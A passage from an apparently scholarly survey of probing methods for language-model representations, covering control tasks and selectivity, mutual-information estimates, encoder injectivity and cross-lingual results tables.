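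Unseen words therefore put a ceiling on control accuracy. If a share $u$ of the test tokens belong to types that never occur in training, and guessing is right for a share $c$ of those, the best accuracy a probe can expect is

$$(1 - u) + u\,c.$$

In the example, one test word in four does not appear in the training data. Verbs, determiners and nouns each make up a quarter of the training tokens, so the best guess for an unseen word is right a quarter of the time. The ceiling on accuracy is therefore $\tfrac34 + \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac14$, or about 81%.

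Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the linguistic task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Two probes might both tag all four test words correctly. If one also gets three of the four control labels right and the other gets one, their selectivities are 25 and 75 points respectively. The first probe could have tagged "the", "office" and "was" by memorising them, which is a less plausible explanation for the second probe's tags.

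Dependency edge prediction needs a different kind of control task, because the answer is a position in the sentence and sentences vary in length. Hewitt and Liang give each word type one of three behaviours, drawn with equal probability: attach to itself, to the first word, or to the last word. Suppose "they" draws the last word, "run" draws itself, and "the" and "office" draw the first word. In "They run the office", "they" attaches to "office" and "office" attaches to "they". No dependency tree allows this, but each word is scored separately, so the attachments don't have to form a tree. In "The run was long", "the" attaches to itself because it is the first word.

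The control task for edges is easier to guess, and probably easier to learn, than the one for tags, because it has three behaviours to memorise instead of 45 labels. Selectivity scores on the two tasks are therefore on different scales and cannot be compared directly.

### How much the probes memorised

Hewitt and Liang ran their main experiments on the first LSTM layer of ELMo with the Penn Treebank, which has 39,832 training sentences. To predict tags, they compared a linear probe with perceptrons of one and two hidden layers. To predict edges, the simplest probe is bilinear and scores each candidate parent $h_j$ of a word $h_i$ by $h_j^\top A h_i$, where $A$ is a learned matrix. The unregularised perceptrons had 1,000 units in each hidden layer. The table gives accuracies in per cent on the development set, and some differences are slightly off because of rounding.

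| Probe and setting | Tags | Control | Selectivity | Edges | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (tags) or bilinear (edges), unregularised | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, unregularised | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP, two hidden layers, unregularised | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Linear or bilinear, dropout 0.4 | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
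| MLP, one hidden layer, dropout 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| MLP, two hidden layers, dropout 0.4 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 |
| Linear or bilinear, chosen for selectivity | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, chosen for selectivity | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| MLP, two hidden layers, chosen for selectivity | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

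Adding a hidden layer to the linear probe raises part-of-speech accuracy by 0.1 points, to 97.3%, and control accuracy by 21.6 points, to 92.8%. Reporting only the part-of-speech accuracy would hide the probe's ability to learn arbitrary labels for words. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the small gain in part-of-speech accuracy may come from the probe's greater expressivity rather than from anything non-linear in how ELMo stores parts of speech. The linear probe can also memorise labels. It gets 71.2% of the control labels right, a capacity they describe as significant.

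The case for simple probes is weaker on dependency edges. The perceptrons are more accurate there, by 3 to 5 points without regularisation, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear function may be unable to extract some information about syntactic trees. For such tasks they would allow a perceptron with settings tuned for selectivity. They also overstate the bilinear probe's advantage. In their text they give its selectivity without regularisation as 16.7, but their table lists 6.6 for that probe and 16.7 for the one with dropout.

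Every tagging probe in the table scores between 97.0% and 97.5% on the real task, so differences in their selectivity come almost entirely from control accuracy. Selectivity here mostly measures how badly a probe memorises.

### Why dropout did not help the perceptrons

Hewitt and Liang tried five ways to constrain a probe: a smaller hidden layer (or, for linear probes, a weight matrix of lower rank), dropout, fewer training sentences, weight decay and early stopping. Dropout was the usual choice in probing papers. It switches off a random share of a network's inputs or hidden units at each training step so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them.

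With dropout, the perceptrons' accuracy on the control task for tags rose slightly, from 92.8% to 93.4% with one hidden layer and from 93.2% to 94.1% with two. This is probably because dropout reduces overfitting, and memorising the control labels is not overfitting. "Run" has the same control label in the training and test sets, so a probe that learns the mapping more robustly will do better on both. Hewitt and Liang argue more generally that regularising to close the gap between training and test accuracy is not enough to make a probe selective.

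Dropout helped the simpler probes, lowering the linear probe's control task accuracy by about 4 points and the bilinear probe's by about 9. The bilinear probe with dropout is twice as selective as the one Hewitt and Liang picked for selectivity (16.7 against 7.9), though 0.6 points less accurate. This contradicts their statement that the chosen settings beat dropout in every case.

Shrinking the hidden layer was the most effective way to constrain the tagging perceptrons. Reducing it from 1,000 units to ten lowered the accuracy of the perceptron with one hidden layer by 0.1 points on real tags and 12.2 points on control labels. The smaller probe has to reduce each vector to ten numbers before it chooses a label, which is apparently enough to separate the parts of speech but not to distinguish the arbitrary labels assigned to thousands of words.

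A probe's number of weights is a poor predictor of how much it can memorise. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 dimensions, so the full linear probe has about 46,000 weights and the ten-unit perceptron about 11,000. Yet the perceptron gets 80.6% of the control labels right, compared with 71.2% for the linear probe. A linear probe restricted to rank 10, with as many weights as the perceptron, gets 64.0%.

The remaining methods worked better on one task than on the other. Training on 10% or 1% of the sentences, as Zhang and Bowman had done, raised selectivity on tags but greatly lowered accuracy on edges. Weight decay was especially useful for edges. Early stopping had little effect on tags and some effect on the perceptrons' selectivity on edges. No method worked across a broad range of settings, so finding a selective perceptron requires searching through them. Linear and bilinear probes were the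 most selective in the study and didn't require this search.

### ELMo's layers and an untrained encoder

Several groups had found that probes tag parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first LSTM layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang asked whether the first layer represents parts of speech better or just makes individual words easier to recognise. They added a third representation, Proj0, which comes from running an untrained bidirectional LSTM over ELMo's trained, character-based word vectors. Each cell below gives accuracy, then selectivity, for probes without regularisation.

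| Task and probe | Proj0 | ELMo, layer 1 | ELMo, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags, linear | 96.3 / 20.6 | 97.2 / 26.0 | 96.6 / 31.4 |
| Tags, MLP with one hidden layer | 97.1 / 1.6 | 97.3 / 4.5 | 97.0 / 8.8 |
| Edges, bilinear | 79.9 / −4.3 | 89.7 / 6.7 | 84.5 / 6.2 |
| Edges, MLP with one hidden layer | 86.5 / −9.0 | 92.5 / −1.0 | 89.5 / 1.4 |

(The figures for edges on layer 1 differ slightly from those in the previous table, although the settings are the same.)

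With a linear probe, layer 1 is 0.6 points more accurate than layer 2 on part-of-speech tagging, but layer 2 is 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on layer 1 may be using word identity, which is a strong clue to a word's part of speech and is easier to access in the layer directly above the word vectors.

Control accuracy, which is accuracy minus selectivity, supports the claim about availability. For the linear probe, it is 75.7% on Proj0, 71.2% on layer 1 and 65.2% on layer 2, and the other three rows show the same order. Word identity is therefore harder to extract from layer 1 than from Proj0, and harder still from layer 2. This agrees with Zhang and Bowman's finding that neighbouring words are easiest to extract from untrained encoders.

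In dependency edge prediction, the bilinear probe is less selective on layer 2 (6.2) than on layer 1 (6.7), although Hewitt and Liang write that layer 2 is more selective for all probes on both tasks. The probe's control task accuracy is lower on layer 2, but its accuracy on real edges falls by slightly more.

The comparison with Proj0 is more relevant to the objection from untrained encoders. With a perceptron probe, part-of-speech tagging accuracy is 97.0% on ELMo's second layer and 97.1% on Proj0. Judged by accuracy, training the encoder seems to have contributed nothing. Hewitt and Liang answer that the probe on layer 2 cannot rely on word identity as much as the probe on Proj0 can, so it must be using properties that emerged in training.

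That answer is plausible, but the control task does not establish it. High control accuracy shows that a probe could memorise words, not that it did so on the real task. Word-level information may also help a probe with low control accuracy, because a probe on trained word vectors can often tell that a word is an adjective without being able to tell which adjective it is. A linear probe on Proj0 has a selectivity of 20.6, although that encoder has learned nothing from text. Positive selectivity on tags is therefore not evidence that an encoder learned parts of speech, and selectivity scores need a baseline as much as accuracy scores do.

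### Whether a probe should lose marks for memorising

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) agree that probing needs controlled baselines but reject control tasks. They argue from mutual information that one should always use the most accurate probe available. On that basis, they criticise the design of control tasks, the idea of penalising memorisation, and the conclusions Hewitt and Liang draw from unselective probes.

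They object that the control task's structure removes ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in a control task it always has the same label. Combined with random labels, they argue, this makes the task fairly trivial and unlike natural language. The description is accurate. The control task is easier than the real one because context never matters, but harder because what a probe learns about one word type doesn't help with another. Since the tasks differ in both ways, the difference between their accuracies does not measure a specific quantity. It can rank probes on the same vectors, but a selectivity of 26 does not mean that 26 points of the linear probe's accuracy came from ELMo.

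Because the control task gives each word type a single label, it tests whether a probe has memorised words, but not whether it has memorised configurations of neighbouring words. Zhang and Bowman suggested that memorising such configurations explained the success of the probe on their untrained LSTM. A probe could therefore do badly on the control task and still owe part of its accuracy on the real task to memorised configurations.

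Pimentel and colleagues point out that a "probe" with no learned parameters solves the control task optimally. This probe is a lookup table that guesses the most common label for new words, and it reaches the ceiling given above. Hewitt and Liang intended a pure memoriser to be the best possible model, since they wanted a task that could only be solved by memorising. Their paper also contains an answer to the objection that the task is trivial. Unlike the table, a probe must first recover each word from its vector, and the linear probe's 71.2% shows that the task is not trivial for a probe.

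Choosing probes for selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues question why anyone should want that, since knowing a language takes a great deal of memory, most obviously for learning words. This is true of speakers and no doubt of language models, but a control task tests the probe's memory. If the probe learns from the treebank that "office" is a noun, that fact came from the annotations, and finding it in the probe's weights reveals nothing about ELMo. The penalty on memorisation therefore seems justified when the aim is to find out what the model learned, but less so when the aim is to measure how much can be predicted from the vectors.

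Pimentel and colleagues also reinterpret the errors that Hewitt and Liang found when they trained ten linear probes and ten perceptrons on part-of-speech tags. The perceptrons were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment". But they often labelled singular proper nouns ending in -s as plural, such as "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co.", and the linear probes made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang guessed that the perceptron detects signs of plurality and signs of a proper name separately and combines them itself, which would make it a less faithful guide to the distinctions in ELMo's representations. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more complex probe is more accurate overall and so misleads less often. That reply is weak, because the two kinds of probe differ by only 0.1 points in overall accuracy. Hewitt and Liang's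 explanation was also untested, since nobody had checked how the perceptron arrived at the plural label.

Pimentel and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same Proj0 results. They argue that if a perceptron on ELMo's second layer does no better than the baseline, a stronger probe is needed, and that ELMo's advantage with a linear probe means only that the information may be more accessible in ELMo. They describe the baseline as ELMo's word-type layer, although Proj0 also passes those vectors through an untrained LSTM that mixes in context. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because they acknowledge that the work on control tasks can also be read as being about ease of extraction. They object that nobody had defined ease of extraction rigorously.

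### When the representation helps with the random labels

Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks as tasks that only the probe can learn. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) report a result that casts doubt on this description. They turn each example into a prompt for GPT-2, a Transformer trained to predict the next word, and read the answer from the probabilities it assigns to a set of new label symbols, so their method needs no separate classifier. They keep GPT-2's weights frozen and train a prefix, a sequence of vectors placed before the prompt to steer the model towards the task.

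For the control task, they gave each distinct word one random part-of-speech tag, as in the original design. They then ran everything again on a copy of GPT-2 with all its parameters, including the word vectors, reset to random values.

| Method | Model | Tags | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Trained | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| MLP probe | Trained | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
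| Logistic regression | Trained | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Prompting | Random | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| MLP probe | Random | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Logistic regression | Random | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

The two standard checks give conflicting results for prompting. On the random model, prompting scores 13.14%, barely above the 12.58% from always choosing the most common tag, so it appears to learn almost nothing by itself. On the control task, however, it is the least selective of the three methods.

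Li and colleagues argue that the control task is at fault. Control accuracy falls for every method when the model is random, from 74.48% to 7.66% in the case of prompting. If accuracy on the random labels depended only on the probe, it should be the same with any vectors. They conclude that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe.

This is right, and the ELMo results already suggested it, since the same linear probe got 75.7% of the control labels right from Proj0 and 65.2% from ELMo's second layer. To solve a control task, the probe has to recognise the word from its vector and then recall the label it learned for that word in training. Only the second step fits the description "learned by the probe itself". If the vectors are held fixed, differences in control accuracy come mainly from the probes. But control accuracy reflects both steps in a comparison between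 two models, or between a classifier on top of a network and a prefix that alters what happens inside it.

The size of the drop on random GPT-2 should be interpreted cautiously, though. The MLP probe scored 47.89%, far below what a lookup table achieves on English tags, so it evidently failed to recognise most words in the random network's output. Zhang and Bowman's probes did not have this problem with a random LSTM. Li and colleagues trained every probe for a single pass over the data, which may have been too little for such vectors. Their results also don't isolate the effect of a hidden layer in the probe, because the logistic regression used only GPT-2's last layer and the MLP probe used a learned mixture of all twelve.

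They admit they do not know why prompting does best on the trained model and worst on the random one. Lower expressivity cannot be the explanation, since it would lower performance on both models. They suggest that the prefix works through the network's own layers, which give it a lot of useful structure when they are trained but only noise when they are random.

### What the random labels are attached to

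A control task works because the labelled items, such as words, occur in both the training data and the test data. A probe that has memorised the label of "office" can use it when "office" appears again. Hewitt and Liang contrast this design with earlier experiments by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2017), which assigned a new random label to every example to test whether neural networks can fit pure noise.

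Labels of that kind are useful for measuring accuracy on the training set, where a powerful network can reach a high score by memorising every example. On held-out data they reveal nothing about a probe's capacity. Suppose a test label takes the value $k$ with probability $p_k$, independently of the vector and of everything in the training set. Whatever the probe has learned, its expected accuracy is

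$$\sum_k P(\text{probe predicts } k)\; p_k \;\le\; \max_k p_k.$$

The bound is the score from always guessing the most common label, and it is the same for a linear map and a network with a billion weights. A score above it can reveal a fault, such as the same example appearing in both the training and test sets. A score at chance does not show that the probe is too weak to learn the real task on its own.

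Control tasks are still part of the standard account of probing, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* devotes a subsection to them. Recent studies differ in what they assign the control-task labels to.

Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, used the original control task design. They gave each word type in a part-of-speech dataset one random tag, drawn according to the tags' real frequencies, and trained MLP probes with 50 hidden units on seven language models in six languages. Selectivity was mostly positive, which they take as confirmation that the scores reflect what the models encode rather than what the probes memorised. This conclusion is too strong, given the selectivity of 20.6 on Proj0.

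Their figures also show that selectivity scores compare poorly across languages. When each model is scored at its best layer for each language, every model is more selective on isiXhosa than any model is on any other language. AfriBERTa, a model trained from scratch on 11 African languages, scores 18.79 on Swahili, one of its training languages, but 30.87 on isiXhosa, which it wasn't trained on. It is very unlikely to represent isiXhosa better. A more likely cause is that isiXhosa builds long words out of many parts, so more of the test words are new, which lowers the maximum control accuracy. Aduah and Meyer also represent each word by the vector of its first piece, which may identify a long word less well. Comparing models within one language makes more sense because they all have the same control labels.

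They did not extend the control to their other two tasks. Topic classification gives each news article a single label, and articles do not recur as words do. In named entity recognition, the labels belong to names, which may be several words long, and how to assign random behaviour to such spans is not obvious. For both tasks, they used comparisons with randomised networks instead.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* assigns the labels to token positions. In this paper, Mehrafarin and Konstas let a model reason step by step and saved the hidden state at each token. They then inserted each state into a run in which the same model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if the answer was correct and "failed" otherwise, and trained a linear probe to predict this label from the state.

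The obvious shortcut here is position rather than word type. States early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by working out how far along the chain a state is. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore built a control in which all states at the same position share one fixed random label, drawn to preserve the overall success rate. As in the original control tasks, a probe can carry what it memorised over to new examples, in this case because every chain has a first token, a second and so on.

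Their other control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, separately within each of the five groups of questions used for cross-validation. Position 10, for example, keeps its true success rate, but its successes are assigned to questions at random. A probe can then learn only how often each position succeeds. Unlike a complete shuffle, this control preserves those rates and so measures how well a probe can perform using them alone.

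The figures are areas under the ROC curve, averaged over 25 tasks at one layer of each model. The area is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen recovering state above a randomly chosen failed one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Real labels | One random label per position | Labels shuffled within positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
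| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The real probe beats the shuffled control on every task for both models, and it beats the fixed-label control on all but one, where Qwen's probe is close to chance. Position is therefore not the main source of its success. However, neither control accounts for token identity. If states at a word like "therefore" recover the answer unusually often, a probe could improve its score by recognising the word. Measuring how easily it could do this would require a control with one random label per token type. Mehrafarin and Konstas cite the original paper for the view that linear probes are too simple to learn a task by themselves, but a linear probe in that paper learned 71.2% of an arbitrary task.

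Other papers mention only "random labels". *To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) lists random-label controls alongside linear probes that distinguish a model's hidden states for a blank image from those for a real one, with at least 99% balanced accuracy at the best layer. The phrase covers both kinds of design, so readers need to know what the labels were attached to in order to interpret a low control score.

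Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) base a conclusion in *Reasoning Theater* on a random-label control. They trained probes to predict which of four answers the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 would eventually give, using its hidden states from an unfinished chain of reasoning. Their probe uses attention, so it learns how heavily to weight each token's vector when combining them. It reached 87.98% accuracy on held-out questions, while an identical probe trained on random labels reached 28.24%, about chance. They infer that the attention probe is "reading out information rather than performing separate extra computation".

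They do not explain how they drew the random labels. If each question got its own, the inequality above applies, and any probe would have scored 28.24%, including one powerful enough to work out the answers by itself. Their results by layer support their conclusion better. Attention probes of the same design, trained on the same questions with the real labels, could decode the answer from about layer 20 of DeepSeek-R1 onwards but not from the layers below. The lower layers also carry information about the words of the question, so a probe that could solve the questions by itself should have had some success there too.

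## Probing as estimating mutual information

Hewitt and Liang treat a probe's capacity to learn as a source of error, but Pimentel and colleagues treat it as an asset because they see probing as a way to measure how much information a representation carries about a label. They therefore advise using the most accurate probe available. They also use the same theory to prove the awkward result that BERT's vectors carry exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentences BERT was given.

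### Entropy and mutual information

Let $T$ be the label of a word drawn at random from a text. Its entropy is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before one knows anything about the word:

$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\,\log_2 p(t).$$

If every word has the same label, the entropy is zero. With 16 equally common labels it is 4 bits.

Let $R$ be the representation of the same word. The conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows the vector and the true probability $p(t \mid r)$ of each label given that vector:

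$$H(T \mid R) = -\mathbb{E}_{(t,r)}\big[\log_2 p(t \mid r)\big].$$

The mutual information is the difference between the two:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

Suppose half the words in a text are "run" and half are "office". "Run" is a noun half the time and a verb half the time, and "office" is always a noun. Three quarters of the tokens are then nouns, so the tag entropy $H(T)$ is about 0.81 bits. The word type determines the tag of "office" but leaves one bit of uncertainty for "run", which averages 0.5 bits per token. The word type therefore carries about 0.31 bits of information about the tag. If the vectors also reflect the context well enough to settle every case of "run", they carry all 0.81 bits.

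### Why the most accurate probe gives the best estimate

Nobody knows the true probabilities $p(t \mid r)$. A probe supplies its own estimate of them, $q(t \mid r)$, and its average error in bits on new examples is the cross-entropy:

$$H_q(T \mid R) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(t \mid r)\big] = \underbrace{-\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 p(t \mid r)\big]}_{H(T \mid R)} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\log_2 \frac{p(t \mid r)}{q(t \mid r)}\Big]}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

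The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the probe's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise. The cross-entropy is therefore never below the conditional entropy, and

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

Apart from sampling error in the test set, every probe underestimates the information in the vectors, and the probe with the lowest cross-entropy underestimates it least. In the example, a probe that always gives the correct tag a probability of 90% has a cross-entropy of 0.15 bits, so it yields an estimate of 0.66 bits when the vectors carry 0.81. Deliberately choosing a weaker probe would make the estimate lower and less accurate.

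Pimentel and colleagues head this argument "Bigger Probes are Better", which slightly overstates the bound, because a large probe that overfits has a high cross-entropy on new sentences and gives a poor estimate. Their procedure follows the bound more closely. For each estimate, they trained 50 perceptrons with randomly chosen settings, including the number and size of the layers, and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data.

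They also use this bound to reject Hewitt and Liang's question of whether a high score means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task, calling it a false dichotomy. Learning the task means bringing $q(t \mid r)$ closer to $p(t \mid r)$, which cannot push the cross-entropy below $H(T \mid R)$. If the vectors carried no information about the tags, even the best possible probe could only predict from the tags' overall frequencies. Even a probe that has memorised "office" as a noun can use that fact only when the word can be identified from the vector.

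This is correct as a claim about information, but Hewitt and Liang may not have been asking about information in this sense. They wanted to know what ELMo had learned about parts of speech, and a probe can identify the word "office" from its vector even if the network has learned nothing about nouns.

### Why BERT's vectors carry no more and no less than the sentence

The theorem rests on the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. For any function $c$,

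$$I(T;R) \ge I\big(T;c(R)\big).$$

Anyone who has $R$ can compute $c(R)$, and so can predict the label $T$ from $R$ at least as well as from $c(R)$. Applying $c$ can therefore lose information about $T$ but cannot add any.

Pimentel and colleagues also assume that BERT never produces the same vector for two different sentences or for two positions in one sentence. BERT then has an inverse, a function that maps the vectors of a sentence $S$ back to $S$.

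1. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone, so $I(T;S) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S))$.
2. Applying the inverse to the vectors is also processing, so $I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \ge I\big(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))\big)$.
3. The inverse returns the original sentence, so the right-hand side of step 2 is $I(T;S)$ again.

The upper and lower bounds on the information in BERT's vectors are equal, so the information must equal both. The assumption makes even a single word's vector unique to its sentence and position, so one vector is enough to recover the whole sentence and the word's position in it.

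The proof holds for any injective encoder, meaning one that gives different vectors to different inputs, whether or not it has been trained. A network with random weights can be injective. If Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM is injective, a perfect probe would tag words exactly as well from its vectors as from those of their bidirectional language model. The 3-point gap they found would then come from how close their probes were to perfect on each. The same applies to ELMo's two layers. Earlier researchers had read differences between layers as evidence of where a network stores syntax, but under the same assumption the layers contain equal information about it.

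Pimentel and colleagues accept this conclusion. They write that, on their definition, looking for syntax in contextual vectors is "nonsensical" because the answer is known in advance. Later researchers often start from the same premise. *Before the Choice* (2026), which proposes a framework for studying whether language models represent what lies ahead, grants that a deterministic model's hidden states contain no information that is absent from its input. Its stated aim is to find out how the model represents, organises and perhaps uses the information in that input.

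Some representations discard part of the input, so the theorem does not imply that all representations are equally informative. An average of word vectors loses word order, so no probe could have detected swapped words from it. The vectors of Zhang and Bowman's forward language model leave out the words to the right, so they carry less information about some supertags than those of the untrained bidirectional LSTM. Mutual information can detect losses like these, but it cannot distinguish two encoders that both keep all of the input.

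### Whether the vectors are in fact unique

Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT gives different sentences different vectors. They argue that there are countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so two sentences should be infinitely unlikely to share one. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, because BERT's vectors are not drawn at random. A network whose weights were all zero would have the same space of possible vectors but would map every sentence to the same one.

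*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, two different prompts give different last vectors in decoder-only Transformers such as GPT-2, where each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The proof treats the squared distance between the two vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The paper constructs one setting of the weights that separates the prompts, which rules out the first possibility. Weights drawn from a continuous distribution therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same vector. The paper also shows that a finite number of gradient descent steps cannot change this, so the result covers both untrained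 and trained models.

They also searched for collisions among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found no two last-token vectors within $10^{-6}$ of each other in any layer of any model tested. The smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. Their algorithm reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error from the vectors at every position of one layer of GPT-2 Small.

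This proof does not cover BERT, because each position in BERT also receives information from later positions. Even in GPT-2, the vector of a word in mid-sentence can identify only the text up to that word. Pimentel and colleagues also say they ignore the computer's limited numerical precision. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, a Transformer's final vectors for distinct long sequences can become arbitrarily close, and eventually too close to distinguish at that precision. Still, the assumption seems safe for the short sentences of a treebank.

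Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason. We can learn little about probing from this, because their algorithm recovers a word by running the network on candidate words until one produces the observed vector. A probe has no access to the network and must learn from a limited set of annotated vectors.

Removing all limits on the analyst's tools causes the same problem for causal abstraction, a method that tests whether a network implements a given algorithm. The analyst translates hidden states into the algorithm's variables, swaps parts of the translated states between inputs and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the translation can be any function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any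 algorithm. In the paper's experiments, randomly initialised language models matched an algorithm perfectly on a task they could not perform. As training went on, a simpler translation was enough for a perfect match, which suggests that training led the network to encode the relevant variables more simply.

### Control functions and gain

Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline, and they replaced the control task with what they call a control function. A control task keeps the vectors and randomises the labels. A control function $c$ keeps the labels and strips something from the vectors. The gain is the information lost in the process:

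$$\mathcal{G}(T,R,c) = I(T;R) - I\big(T;c(R)\big) = H\big(T \mid c(R)\big) - H(T \mid R).$$

The difference $I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$ cannot be negative, by the data-processing inequality. It equals the conditional mutual information $I(T;R \mid c(R))$, which is the information about $T$ that the full vector $R$ adds when the stripped vector $c(R)$ is already known.

Their control functions remove context by mapping BERT's vector back to the word type, which the uniqueness assumption makes possible in principle, and then looking up a single vector for that type. In one version this is a fastText vector, trained on text in the language being probed. In the other, which they call one-hot, each type starts with a random vector that is adjusted as the probe trains. In practice, the comparison means training one probe on BERT's vectors and another on static word vectors, as Tenney and colleagues and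 others had done. The theory adds a way to interpret the difference between the two probes' results in bits.

In the invented text of "run" and "office", the word type leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty and the sentence leaves none, so the gain is 0.5 bits. That figure describes how ambiguous the words are and how far context resolves the ambiguity, and every injective encoder would yield it. Pimentel and colleagues conclude more generally that, with perfect probes, the gain is $I(T;S \mid W)$, where $W$ is the word type, and that it provides "insights about language and not about the actual representations".

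### The results in English

The experiments used multilingual BERT, a model trained on text in many languages, and annotated sentences in eleven of those languages. The English data has 16 part-of-speech tags, with an entropy of 3.61 bits. The best probe on BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, so BERT's vectors carry at least 3.38 bits about the tag, or 94% of the total. The best probes on fastText and one-hot vectors had cross-entropies of 0.39 and 0.64 bits. BERT's estimated gain is therefore 0.16 bits over fastText and 0.41 over one-hot vectors.

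Pimentel and colleagues express these gains as shares of the total entropy, 4.4% and 11.4%, and call BERT's advantage over fastText small. The same 0.16 bits is about two fifths of the uncertainty that remained with fastText. BERT's probe was 95% accurate and fastText's was 90%, so BERT halved the errors. Both descriptions are correct, and the choice between them depends on whether the question is how much of English tagging requires context or how well BERT supplies that context.

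Comparing the two controls shows how far the estimates can be from the truth. As long as no two words share a vector, fastText and one-hot vectors both identify the word type and nothing else, so their true mutual information with the tag is identical. Yet the estimates differ by 0.25 bits, more than the gain attributed to BERT. A third version, with random vectors that stayed fixed during training, left 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the tag. All of this variation is probe error, since random vectors don't help a probe with unfamiliar words.

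### Eleven languages

The next table shows how many bits of uncertainty about the part-of-speech tag remained with each kind of vector, and the estimated gain over fastText. Some gains differ by 0.01 from the difference between the listed values because of rounding.

| Language | Training tokens | Total entropy | Left by BERT | Left by fastText | Left by one-hot | Gain over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
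| Basque | 72,869 | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.80 | −0.06 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| English | 203,762 | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.80 | −0.06 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 3.24 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 | −0.03 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.27 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 3.17 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 1.49 | 0.14 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.57 | −0.11 |
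| Telugu | 5,082 | 2.73 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.93 | −0.00 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 3.23 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.09 |

BERT beats fastText in only five of the eleven languages, although it beats one-hot vectors in all of them. Pimentel and colleagues infer that most of the information needed for part-of-speech tagging is in the word itself, and that tagging is not a very informative task for probing contextual vectors.

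This inference is sound regardless of how well the BERT probe performs. Context cannot remove more uncertainty than remains once the word type is known, and that uncertainty is at most the fastText probe's cross-entropy. So no encoder could gain more than 0.39 bits over the word type in English, or 0.11 bits in Czech.

Dependency labelling leaves more room for context. Here the control strips the context from the vectors of both words.

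| Language | Total entropy | Left by BERT | Left by fastText | Left by one-hot | Gain over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 4.03 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 1.39 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 4.24 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| English | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | 4.42 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 1.77 | 0.10 |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 0.77 | 1.13 | 1.52 | 0.36 |
| Korean | 4.17 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 1.50 | 0.36 |
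| Marathi | 4.01 | 1.39 | 1.65 | 2.26 | 0.26 |
| Tamil | 3.78 | 1.17 | 1.23 | 2.44 | 0.06 |
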